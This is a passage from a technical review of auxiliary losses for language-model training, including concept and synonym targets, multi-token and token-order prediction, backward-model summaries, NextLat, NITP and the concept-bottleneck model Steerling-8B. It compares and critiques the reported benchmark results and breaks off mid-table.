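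Three control experiments make the result more credible. The first replaced each set of synonyms with random words from the same pool. This worked best at λ = 0.25 and did increasing harm at higher values, so the benefit of the real sets does not come from just making the targets less strict. The other two used ordinary training, and both also produced worse sentence vectors. One trained on copies of the text with synonyms swapped in. The other gave nouns, verbs and adjectives five times their normal weight, which Zhang and colleagues chose to match the synonym models' overall perplexity.

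The human-similarity test favours this method, since it rewards a model for giving differently worded sentences similar vectors. The synonym models answered science and factual questions better than models given ordinary further training, but did no better on common sense.

Overall perplexity was about 1 to 2 points higher than after ordinary further training, and roughly the same as before any further training. It was lower on nouns, verbs and adjectives alone, which is surprising because at λ = 1 the loss gives no extra credit for predicting the exact word. The overall increase must have come from the other tokens, such as "the" and punctuation, which make up about three quarters of the text. Zhang and colleagues consider this a reasonable tradeoff for better predictions of meaningful words. It probably is for a developer who mainly wants sentence vectors, but generating text also requires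 good predictions of the other tokens.

Applying the loss to only one word per sequence, or using only a quarter of the data, gave nearly the same agreement with human judgements. This suggests that the models already encoded which words are similar, and that the loss mostly changed how clearly their final hidden states show it. Fine-tuning a model afterwards to produce sentence vectors had a larger effect than the synonym loss.

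*Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) replaces the separate sets for each context with a fixed vocabulary of about 9,000 concepts, each a group of synonyms. Zheng and Shani convert the model's next-token probabilities into concept probabilities and reward the model for predicting the correct concept. In models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this gave lower perplexity than three other training methods at positions where the target word belongs to a concept. Results improved on knowledge and sentiment tasks and stayed about the same on common-sense tasks.

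### Giving credit for any plausible word

*Lightweight Surrogate-Assisted Language Model Pretraining*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further by accepting words with different meanings. A small language model picks a few tokens that fit the context, and the loss treats them as correct alongside the real next token. After "she went to the", for example, "bank", "office" and "gym" could all count as correct. Unlike in distillation, the new model doesn't have to match the small model's probabilities. The paper reports better benchmark results with notably less compute and fewer tokens.

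This target is less specific than the next word, but it is not a concept in the usual sense, since the accepted words may have nothing in common except that they fit. It could help simply because each training example shows only one of many possible continuations, and the small model supplies some of the others. If so, the benefit should be greatest early in training and shrink once the larger model can identify plausible words better than the small one.

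### Which results are comparable?

| Method | What counts as a concept | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoMix | A feature of GPT-2's hidden state | Pretraining, 69 million to 1.38 billion parameters |
| ConceptLM | The average hidden state of the next four tokens | Pretraining, 70 million to 1.5 billion parameters |
| *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* | Words that can replace each other in one context | Further training, 1 to 8 billion parameters |
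| *Conceptizer* | One of about 9,000 fixed groups of synonyms | 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Surrogate-assisted pretraining | Any of a few tokens that fit the context | Pretraining |

The CoCoMix and ConceptLM experiments are the most similar. Both used GPT-2-style models of about 1.4 billion parameters, trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. CoCoMix lowered the next-token loss by 0.03 nats relative to its own ordinary model, and ConceptLM lowered it by 0.04. But the CoCoMix models trained on 20 billion tokens and the ConceptLM models on 8 billion, so this does not show that ConceptLM is better. ConceptLM's loss was only about 0.014 nats lower than that of ContextLM, which has no explicit concept target.

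The synonym results should be considered separately because those models had already finished pretraining. Another 2 million tokens of training can show little about whether the loss would help a model learn language from the start. Zhang and colleagues leave pretraining with their loss to future work. That experiment would test abstract targets more cleanly than CoCoMix or ConceptLM, because the synonym loss adds no layers, parameters or extra vectors that could explain an improvement.

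## Does predicting a summary of the coming text improve a model?

Most of the concept targets above describe only the next few tokens. A future summary can cover much more text, so a model must anticipate the general direction of the text to predict the summary well. In the largest experiment of this kind, Mahajan and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The model that predicted a learned summary averaged 60.1% on six tests of science, mathematics and programming, against 57.4% for ordinary training, but it took about twice the compute. Predicting simpler summaries, which only list the coming words, worked at best slightly better than predicting one extra token exactly.

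### Multi-token prediction

The main alternative to a summary is to predict several coming tokens exactly. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a model n heads that share all the layers below them. Head k predicts the token k positions ahead:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ Σₖ log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁ … xₜ),  k = 1 … n

The terms with k = 1 make up the ordinary next-token loss, and the rest are an auxiliary loss with λ = 1. Each head contains a full transformer layer, so Gloeckle and colleagues kept the number of parameters equal by removing one shared layer for every head they added. After training, developers can discard the extra heads or use them to draft tokens for the model to check. Drafting made generation up to three times faster.

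Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on code. The table shows the percentage of short Python problems in the MBPP test that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Parameters | Next token only | Two tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 600 million | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
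| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

The extra heads hurt the two smallest models and helped the larger ones. The largest model solved 17% more problems than its ordinary counterpart.

Results on ordinary language were weaker. In models with 7 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of general text, predicting two tokens instead of one made no difference on a set of standard tests, mostly multiple choice, and predicting four slightly lowered scores. After fine-tuning, both versions summarised articles slightly better than the next-token model, but the advantage shrank when training grew to 500 billion tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two-token model was clearly ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion tokens but behind it after 500 billion. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the extra loss helps a model learn step-by-step reasoning from limited data,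 but hinders the model once it has learned it.

Predicting further ahead stopped helping after a few tokens. On code, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicted eight tokens solved barely more MBPP problems than an ordinary one (30.7% against 30.0%), while one that predicted four solved 33.8%. Gloeckle and colleagues also trained models that read code one byte at a time. These did best when they predicted eight bytes, which raised the score from 19.3% to 32.3%. Tokens in this data averaged about 2.7 bytes, so eight bytes is only about three tokens.

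Code may benefit more than prose because code is easier to predict several tokens ahead. When the four-token models used their own predictions as drafts, they produced an average of 3.5 tokens per step on code and 3.1 on books and Wikipedia.

Several large models now use multi-token prediction, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 (Mahajan and colleagues) and Ling-V2 (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*). DeepSeek's version chains the extra heads and gives each one the true tokens in between, so the head that predicts the third token already has the second. The popularity of multi-token prediction is only weak evidence that it improves learning, because faster generation would be reason enough to adopt it.

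### Ranking the coming tokens

Zuhri and colleagues argue that exact prediction is too difficult to be a good auxiliary task. In a small model with 16 heads, each head had a higher loss than the one before it and improved more slowly. Their alternative, token order prediction, ranks the coming tokens by how soon they appear. Every token in the vocabulary gets a target score y = W − d, where d is the distance to its next appearance and W is the size of the window. Tokens that don't appear in the window get a score of minus infinity. A single linear head produces its own scores z, and softmax turns both sets of scores into shares that add up to 1:

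L_order = −Σᵥ softmax(y)ᵥ · log softmax(z)ᵥ

Suppose a model has read "The judge opened", and the text continues "the sealed letter and read it aloud". Each step further away lowers a token's score by 1, which divides its share of the target by about 2.7. The word "the" gets 63%, "sealed" 23%, "letter" 9% and "and" 3%. The last three words together get less than 2%.

Nearly all of the target in token order prediction describes the next four different tokens, however large the window is. This would explain why window size hardly mattered in Zuhri and colleagues' experiment. Models with 340 million parameters averaged 37.7 on seven tests whether the window was 4 or 4,096 tokens, compared with 36.6 for ordinary training. Token order prediction is therefore closer to multi-token prediction than its long window suggests, though it uses one linear head instead of several transformer layers.

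The best loss weight also fits this reading. In another experiment at the same model size, the models did best on most tests when the ranking loss made up 90% of the total. The ranking target is mostly the next token, so such a high weight is less surprising than it would be for a very different task.

For the main comparison, Zuhri and colleagues trained the smallest models on 52 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and the others on 104 billion. The multi-token models predicted four tokens. The table shows average scores on eight tests of knowledge, science and common sense.

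| Parameters | Next token only | Multi-token | DeepSeek's version | Token order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 36.2 | 36.2 | 34.1 | 37.0 |
| 1.8 billion | 44.0 | 44.6 | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| 7 billion | 49.3 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 50.7 |

Token order prediction beat ordinary training at all three sizes. It also improved accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test, by 0.7 to 1.1 points. However, more than half of the average gain at 7 billion parameters came from one trivia test, where the score rose from 24.3% to 30.9%. The same model did slightly worse than the ordinary one on two tests of everyday reasoning, PIQA and Social IQA.

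Zuhri and colleagues then trained their models at the two larger sizes further on mathematics or code. At 1.8 billion parameters, token order prediction raised the GSM8K score by 6.4 points and the score on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, by 3.3. At 7 billion, it raised the GSM8K score by 2.0 points but lowered the MATH score by 1.3. It also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MBPP but lowered its score on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. Each model has only one score on each test, so it is hard to say whether the benefit shrinks as models grow.

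Zuhri and colleagues' results for DeepSeek's version should carry little weight. After the maths training, their 7-billion-parameter model using that version scored 7.5% on GSM8K, compared with 53.5% for the ordinary model. They suspect overfitting.

### A bag of words for a short sentence

The bag of words that Mahajan and colleagues tested gives distant tokens the same standing as near ones. In the example sentence, a window that ends five tokens ahead gives these targets:

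| Coming token | Distance | Share of the ranking target | Entry in the bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 63% | 0 |
| sealed | 2 | 23% | 1 |
| letter | 3 | 9% | 1 |
| and | 4 | 3% | 1 |
| read | 5 | 1% | 1 |
| it | 6 | 0.4% | 0 |
| aloud | 7 | 0.2% | 0 |

The entry for "the" is 0 because the bag leaves out the next token, and "the" doesn't occur again in the window. Every other token in the vocabulary, such as "door" or "penguin", also gets a 0.

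The auxiliary head gives each token i its own probability pᵢ of appearing in the window. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because several tokens can appear. With aᵢ for the entry in the bag and wᵢ for the token's weight, the loss is

L_bag = −Σᵢ wᵢ [aᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Suppose the head gives "letter" a probability of 30%, "door" 25% and "and" 60%. The two nouns have a weight of 2, and "and" has a weight of 0.2 because it is common everywhere. "Letter" adds 2 × 1.20 = 2.40 to the loss. "Door", a reasonable guess that doesn't appear, adds 2 × 0.29 = 0.58. "And" adds only 0.10. Training therefore mainly raises the probability of "letter" and has much less effect on the probability of "and".

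### A summary from a model that reads backwards

A bag of words still includes many tokens that are irrelevant or impossible to predict. Mahajan and colleagues' main method leaves the selection to a second language model that reads from right to left. This model learns to predict each token from the tokens after it. In the example, it reads "aloud it read and letter sealed" and then predicts "the". Its hidden state at that point becomes the target for the forward model, which has read only "The judge opened":

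L_summary = ‖A(hₜ) − rₜ₊₂‖²

Here A is the auxiliary head, hₜ is the output of the forward model's shared layers, and rₜ₊₂ is the backward model's hidden state after reading from the end of the text back to position t + 2. Mahajan and colleagues add this loss to the next-token loss without a separate weight. They need neither the auxiliary head nor the backward model after training.

Squared distance works well as a loss when the target is uncertain. If a text could continue in several ways, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average of the backward states for those continuations, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging largely cancels out details that vary at random between continuations and keeps the features that most of them share.

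It is less clear that the backward state summarises the coming text. The backward model learns to predict only the token just before the text it has read, so its hidden state doesn't have to contain everything important about that text. Hu and colleagues made the same argument about forward models. The forward model may mostly be learning which next tokens are likely given the text that follows them.

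### Two artificial tasks

Mahajan and colleagues first tested the bag of words on the path-star task, in which a model must find the one path that leads to a goal. They used graphs with two paths, so a random guess is right about half the time.

| Extra target | Paths of length 6 | Paths of length 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| One extra token | 66% | 48% |
| Four extra tokens | 97% | 48% |
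| Bag of words for the whole path | 100% | 100% |

This is probably because some parts of the path are easier to find than others. Finding the node just before the goal takes one lookup, finding the one before that takes two, and so on back to the start. At the first step, the bag contains nearly all of these nodes, so the model gets feedback on every stage of tracing the path back. On the longer paths, even four extra heads don't reach the node next to the goal from the first step, so their targets leave out the easiest part of the problem.

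Zuhri and colleagues found a similar pattern on a harder version with five paths. A model trained with token order prediction solved every test graph, while a model that predicted four tokens got 19.5% right. These paths were short enough for the ranking target to give some weight to every node.

The second task, sibling discovery, shows a weakness of the bag of words. Each training sequence lists several unrelated families, with three children followed by their parent, as in "Ada, Ben, Cleo, Smith". A model learns faster which children belong together if it can infer the parent from the first child. Predicting later tokens encourages this, because the parent's name comes last. But a long bag of words also contains members of later families, which the model can't predict.

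All the models eventually learned the task, so Mahajan and colleagues compared how long they took. Predicting the bag of words sped up learning when there were few families, but gave no advantage with more than six. Predicting the learned summary helped for every number of families they tried, from two to ten. In the backward model, several attention heads drew almost entirely on tokens from the current family, which suggests that its hidden states had left out most of the irrelevant names.

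### Results at 8 billion parameters

Mahajan and colleagues trained their large models on web pages, code and mathematical text. Each auxiliary method used one extra head, so multi-token prediction covered only one token beyond the next. ARC is a multiple-choice science test with an easy and a hard part. On the maths and programming tests, a model had 16 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The last row is a simple average of the six scores.

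| Test | Next token only | Multi-token | DeepSeek's version | Bag of 12 tokens | Bag of 100 tokens | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 45.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
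| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Average | 57.4 | 58.1 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 55.6 | 60.1 |

The learned summary has the best average, but the evidence that it helps with mathematics is weak. Ordinary training scores higher on GSM8K, by 71.6 to 70.5. The learned summary is 0.9 points ahead on MATH, where its score has a standard error of 1.7. Mahajan and colleagues emphasise large maths gains over multi-token prediction, but multi-token prediction did worse than ordinary training on both tests, so most of these gains only offset that loss. They also report the GSM8K gain as 3.5 points in their discussion, while the scores in their table differ by 2.7.

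The same is true of the bag of words. Both versions beat multi-token prediction on GSM8K and MATH, and neither beats ordinary training.

The gains in programming are more convincing, but they don't depend on a summary. Predicting the learned summary and predicting one extra token each raised the HumanEval+ score by 6.3 points. The learned summary clearly beats ordinary training and every other method only on ARC-Easy.

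The reported standard errors probably understate the uncertainty. Mahajan and colleagues average three random seeds, yet the standard error on ARC is zero for nearly every method. Separately trained models would almost never have identical scores, so the seeds apparently affected only the testing. A difference of two or three points could come from chance variation between training runs.

Mahajan and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. At this size, the learned summary scored highest on GSM8K (43.6% against 41.0% for ordinary training), made almost no difference on MATH, and scored lower than DeepSeek's version on both programming tests. They conclude that the learned summary benefits more from scale. But two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the larger models were also trained on four times as much text.

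The ARC scores of the 3-billion-parameter models should not count as evidence. They range from 24.5% to 29.3%, and guessing gives about 25%. Zuhri and colleagues' ordinary 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 38.7% on the hard part of ARC after less training, so the larger models probably scored so low because of how the test presented the questions.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict a learned summary had a slightly higher next-token loss than the ordinary model on two collections of unseen text, by 0.010 and 0.004 nats, but it picked the correct next token slightly more often. Mahajan and colleagues argue that the auxiliary loss improved the hidden states in ways that next-token loss doesn't measure.

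### What the backward model costs

The backward model was as large as the forward model and trained for as many steps, which roughly doubled the total compute. Mahajan and colleagues gave every method the same data but did not count the backward model's compute in the comparison. This is common in distillation, where one teacher can be used to train many students. They argue that good text is now scarcer than compute, which may be right for the largest developers, but they did not test how well an ordinary model would do with twice the compute.

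Reusing a backward model would save the compute needed to train it. A developer would still have to run it over the training text to produce the targets, which takes about a third as much compute as training it on the same text.

Another missing comparison is training the auxiliary head to match a second forward model, which would show how much of the gain comes from information about the later text. The backward model had the same size and data as the forward model, so it was not a more capable teacher in the usual sense. However, a second model can learn different things from the same text, and a student may benefit from that even if the teacher processes text in the normal direction.

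### Predicting the model's own next hidden state

NextLat, the method of Teoh and colleagues described earlier, needs no separate teacher, because a small network f predicts the model's own next hidden state. The full loss has two auxiliary terms:

ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

L = L_next + λ₁ · D(ĥₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) + λ₂ · KL(p(· | hₜ₊₁) ‖ p(· | ĥₜ₊₁))

D is a distance that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few bad predictions don't dominate training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the next-token probabilities computed from the real state differ from those computed from the predicted state. Teoh and colleagues can also apply f several times in a row and average the losses over the steps.

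The earlier example of ACA and BCB, in which next-token prediction didn't guarantee a belief state, also shows how NextLat guarantees one. After AC the model must predict A, and after BC it must predict B, so the second hidden states have to differ. If the first states were the same, f would receive the same state and the same token C in both cases, so it could not predict both second states. Reducing the auxiliary loss therefore forces the first state to record whether the sequence began with A or B.

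Teoh and colleagues prove the general version by working backwards from the end of the text. If hₜ gives the right next-token probabilities, and hₜ together with the next token determines hₜ₊₁, then repeating these two steps gives the right probabilities for every possible continuation, which makes hₜ a belief state. The proof only requires predicting one step ahead, but it assumes that training reaches the best possible value of both losses. Real training doesn't, so experiments are needed to measure how much the hidden states improve.

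Removing the guard against collapse described earlier, which treats the real next state as fixed, slightly lowered both auxiliary losses, but probes then predicted later tokens less accurately from the hidden states. The model had apparently made its states easier to predict by making them less informative, so a falling auxiliary loss is not good evidence that the representations are improving.

The table compares NextLat with ordinary and multi-token training. In Countdown, a model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The taxi routes are the Manhattan routes described earlier. The last two rows come from models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, with two steps of extra prediction.

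| Measure | Next token only | Multi-token | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, one extra step | 33.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% |
| Countdown, eight extra steps | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Valid taxi routes despite detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Same continuation after equivalent taxi routes | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Average of eight language tests | 58.8 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu (lower is better) | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.9 |

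On Countdown, NextLat gained far more from a single extra step than multi-token prediction did, but the difference nearly disappeared with eight steps, so NextLat's main advantage there is that it works with a short horizon. On path-star graphs with up to seven paths, NextLat found the right path almost every time, while multi-token prediction did not. When the models were trained on short children's stories, linear probes predicted tokens up to 20 positions ahead more accurately from NextLat's hidden states than from those of the other models.

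The taxi results are mixed. Equivalent routes led to the same continuation more often, as they should if the hidden states are closer to belief states, but 71% is still far from the ideal 100%. Multi-token prediction handled detours just as well without improving on this measure.

NextLat improved results on ordinary language only slightly. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 points, with higher scores on LAMBADA and the science tests but lower scores on three tests of common sense. There was no gain when the model was trained with only one step of prediction. NextLat also raised the next-token loss on FineWeb-Edu by 0.03 nats, about as much as CoCoMix lowered next-token loss in its own experiments. Teoh and colleagues call the accuracy gains modest and inconsistent, and suggest that larger models may be necessary.

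NextLat is most comparable to token order prediction's 1.8-billion-parameter model, which trained on almost the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. On the six tests that both studies used, token order prediction gained an average of 1.3 points over its own baseline and NextLat gained 0.5. This difference may not mean much, because each result comes from one run and the studies used different training code. Neither method requires much extra compute. NextLat trained about 10% more slowly with two steps, and at nearly normal speed with one.

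### Predicting an early-layer vector for the next token

In NITP, short for next implicit token prediction, Zhang and colleagues use the early-layer vector for the next token, zₜ₊₁, as the target. A small network P converts the last hidden state into a prediction of it, and the loss depends on the angle between the two vectors:

L = L_next + λ · [1 − cos(P(hₜ), zₜ₊₁)]

The auxiliary loss is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Their lengths don't matter, which helps because vectors from early and late layers can differ greatly in length. When the loss used squared distance instead, training became unstable and the model did worse than an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues set λ between 0.8 and 1 and treat z as fixed for the same reason as in NextLat.

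The experiments included standard models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest model has 9 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion at a time. The averages cover thirteen tests for mixture-of-experts models and seven for standard ones.

| Model | Next token only | NITP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 500 million | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Standard, 2 billion | 31.9 | 33.7 |
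| Standard, 3 billion | 37.2 | 38.5 |
| Mixture of experts, 1.9 billion | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Mixture of experts, 3 billion | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Mixture of experts, 9 billion | 40.3 | 42.9 |

These are large gains for about 2% more compute, and they appear in all six comparisons. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the largest gains were on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test (15.3% to 21.0%), and C3, a Chinese reading test (56.7% to 63.0%). The next-token loss on unseen text hardly changed. Sentence vectors made by averaging the hidden states of the 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved on 23 of 25 tasks.

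Zhang and colleagues' experiments on that model support their choice of target. On five tests, ordinary training averaged 21.1 and NITP averaged 23.6. Predicting the next token's input vector, which doesn't depend on context, gave 20.7, so the gain doesn't come from predicting the token's identity twice. Predicting the current token's early-layer vector, an almost trivial task because the model has already read the token, gave 18.8. A penalty that pushed the hidden states of different tokens apart gave 20.8, so spreading out the hidden states is not enough to produce the gain.

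Other variations suggest that chance plays a large part in these scores. Introducing the auxiliary loss 1,000 steps into training, instead of at the start, reduced the average from 23.6 to 21.2, almost the level of ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss has to shape the representations early, but it would be surprising if such a short delay removed nearly the whole benefit. The average also varied unevenly with the choice of layer, from 22.1 for layer 6 to 21.2 for layer 8 and 22.2 for layer 14. The paper gives no error ranges and doesn't compare NITP with multi-token prediction, so an independent repetition would be especially valuable.

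### What makes a summary useful

The target has to be predictable. Mahajan and colleagues trained a head to predict one exact token, chosen at random from a window of coming text. As the window grew from 4 to 12 to 32 tokens, their 8-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests fell from 55.0 to 54.0 to 48.0, always below the score with ordinary training. Predicting a bag of words for the 12-token window instead gave an average of 58.4. This is the best direct evidence that an abstract target can help where an exact one at the same distance hurts. The comparison isn't perfect, because the bag also gives the model feedback on every token in the window instead of one.

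A summary also has to cover the part of the text that matters. On the longer path-star graphs, that meant most of the path, and four extra tokens were not enough. Ordinary tests seem to require much less. Token order prediction improved scores with a target that hardly extends beyond four tokens, and the target in NITP contains nothing beyond the next token. If those gains are real, they come from better feedback about the immediate future, not from planning.

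A longer window includes more irrelevant text. Extending the bag of words from 12 to 100 tokens raised the GSM8K score from 69.9% to 71.4%, perhaps because the bag then covered more of a worked solution. But it lowered the ARC-Easy score from 73.7% to 66.2%, well below that of ordinary training. Words 100 tokens ahead may be useful targets in a mathematical argument, where later steps follow from earlier ones, but mostly noise on a web page that has changed topic, so no fixed window will suit both.

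The learned summary and NextLat do not require choosing a window. The backward model can read to the end of the text, and its training favours information that helps predict the preceding token. NextLat predicts only one or two steps ahead, but each hidden state has to contain the information used to predict the next, so information about distant text can pass back through the chain of hidden states. Both methods select information imperfectly, because the backward model needs to keep only what helps predict one token, and NextLat's small network has to predict every part of the next hidden state, including parts that may never matter again.

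## Can training on labelled concepts make a model easier to interpret?

Developers can train a model on labelled concepts to make its internal calculations easier to read. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B for this purpose. They can split the score it gives any token into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. In their tests, the concepts supplied about 88% of the scores, but three quarters of the concepts had no name during training. Using concepts seems to reduce the performance of smaller models only slightly. The effect at 8 billion parameters is unknown, because Madsen and colleagues did not train a matching model without concepts.

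### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. A network that identifies birds, for example, might first score how likely it is that the bird has a red breast or a hooked beak, and then name the species from those concept scores alone. If the second step uses a weighted sum of the scores, anyone can see how much each concept contributed to the answer.

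Training needs two losses. The concept loss measures the error in c against concept labels, and the prediction loss measures the error in y. The concept loss is an auxiliary loss, but after training, developers can't discard the head that predicts c because the model uses c to predict y.

A strict bottleneck loses any information that the named concepts leave out. This is a serious problem for language, since no list of topics determines whether the next word is "the" or "a". A 2024 version for generative models therefore adds a second channel for the missing information, and a third loss that discourages this channel from repeating what the concepts already contain. The second channel lets the model predict well, but if the predictions depend mostly on that channel, the named concepts explain little about them.

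### Labelling a trillion tokens

Madsen and colleagues first built a list of concepts covering web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, using an automated system called Atlas. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter language model, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. The tags for a passage about fishing in a Pokémon episode included "anime", "lighthearted" and "lure use".

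This gave 14 million different tags, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 80,000 groups by meaning. Mistral-Small rated each group's coherence, and the researchers dropped about 17,000 that scored poorly. Mistral-Small then named the rest. The researchers merged near-duplicates and added short lists for tone, demographic references and alignment, which brought the total to 33,732 concepts. Science accounts for 38% of them.

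Running a 24-billion-parameter model on the whole training collection would have taken a lot of compute, so Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller annotator, with about 600 million parameters, on 2.3 million of the labelled chunks. The annotator then labelled 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens. This labelling took about 2% as much compute as training Steerling-8B, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token.

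The labels are rough. Mistral-Small rated how well they fit the text on a scale from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). Concepts derived from its own tags averaged 3.50, and the annotator's labels for new text averaged 2.94. Mistral-Small was partly rating its own output, but people who rated small samples from the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than it did.

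### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless group of tags. To check for this, Madsen and colleagues sampled 100 concepts and listed the words most typical of each, using a ratio called lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word has a lift of 20 if it is 20 times as common in chunks with the concept as in the whole collection. Nine people saw only these word lists, named each one, and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%.

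Eight people then rated how well different names fit the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names are clearly better than the wrong names, so they are not arbitrary. Their lead over human names is less meaningful, because Mistral-Small had access to the underlying tags and the people had only the word lists. The study also covers a tiny share of the library. It tests the names against text, but doesn't test whether a model trained on the labels represents the same concepts internally.

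### Splitting a score into concepts

Steerling-8B has a concept module between its last layer and the head that scores tokens. One part of the module reads the hidden state h and gives each named concept i an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. Another part does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, with activations uⱼ. Every concept has its own learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The module multiplies the vectors by their activations and adds them up, and the remainder ε is whatever is left of the hidden state:

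k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ,  û = Σ uⱼUⱼ,  ε = h − k̂ − û

The score for a token y, before softmax, comes from multiplying the hidden state by the token's vector W_y. This operation is linear, so the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose a model has read "The jury returned a" and is scoring the token "verdict". Hidden states in Steerling-8B have 4,096 numbers, but this example uses two. Let the hidden state h be (3, 2) and the vector for "verdict" be (1, 2). The score is their dot product, 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7.

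| Part | Calculation | Resulting vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept, "court proceedings" | 0.9 × (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 3.6 |
| Named concept, "formal tone" | 0.5 × (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.8 × (0.5, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 2.0 |
| Remainder | h minus the vectors above | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 |
| Total | | (3, 2) | 7.0 |

Switching off "court proceedings" lowers the score by exactly 3.6, provided the remainder stays at its original value. If the module recalculated the remainder, the missing vector would reappear there and the score would return to 7.

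Madsen and colleagues stress that this split is exact, but it would be exact even if the concept vectors were random, because the remainder always makes up the difference. The split is useful only if the remainder is small and the names accurately describe what the concepts do. The training losses are meant to achieve both.

### The four training losses

The total loss is

L = L_token + λ₁ L_concept + λ₂ L_rec + λ₃ L_indep

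with all three loss weights set to 1. L_token is the ordinary next-token loss, or its equivalent for a diffusion model, calculated after the concept module.

The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole chunk and don't indicate which tokens express the concept. The module therefore combines its activations for the chunk's tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

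k_chunk = 1 − Π (1 − kₜ)

If the activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the chunk has the label, the loss for that concept is −log 0.64, or 0.45 nats. A single activation near 1 is enough to bring this loss close to zero. If the chunk doesn't have the label, higher activations increase the loss. This can penalise correct predictions, because the annotator learned from tags that recorded only some of the concepts present.

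The reconstruction loss, L_rec, trains the unnamed concepts to account for the part of the hidden state that the correct named concepts don't. It is the squared distance between û and h − k̂, where k̂ is calculated from the labels. When this loss is low, little of the hidden state is left for the remainder.

The independence loss, L_indep, measures how strongly k̂ and û vary together across tokens. If an unnamed concept became active whenever "court proceedings" did, it might take over part of the named concept's role, and the contributions in the table would be misleading.

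L_rec and L_indep adjust only the part of the module that handles unnamed concepts, so the concept loss is the only one of the three auxiliary losses that changes the shared layers.

Early in training, the module's predictions of named concepts are poor, so Madsen and colleagues start by using the labels in their place when calculating token scores, then gradually switch to the predictions. Using the labels also limits concept leakage, in which a concept's activation carries information that its name doesn't describe. In a smaller test model, the researchers compared using the labels half the time with phasing them out completely during pretraining. Phasing them out did not hurt performance, but an automated rating of how well the concepts matched their names was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the labels were used half the time.

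They also tried removing the remainder, so that every score came entirely from concepts. This lowered the test model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, from 36% to about 31%, so they kept the remainder.

### What the concepts cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues compared next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. The next-token results are directly relevant to the losses in this report. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in hidden tokens, somewhat like BERT, and generates text by revealing hidden positions step by step.

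For each family, the researchers chose four compute budgets. At each budget they trained models of four to six sizes, giving the larger models less text, and estimated the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a curve through the four estimates.

| Family | Fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute, without concepts | With concepts |
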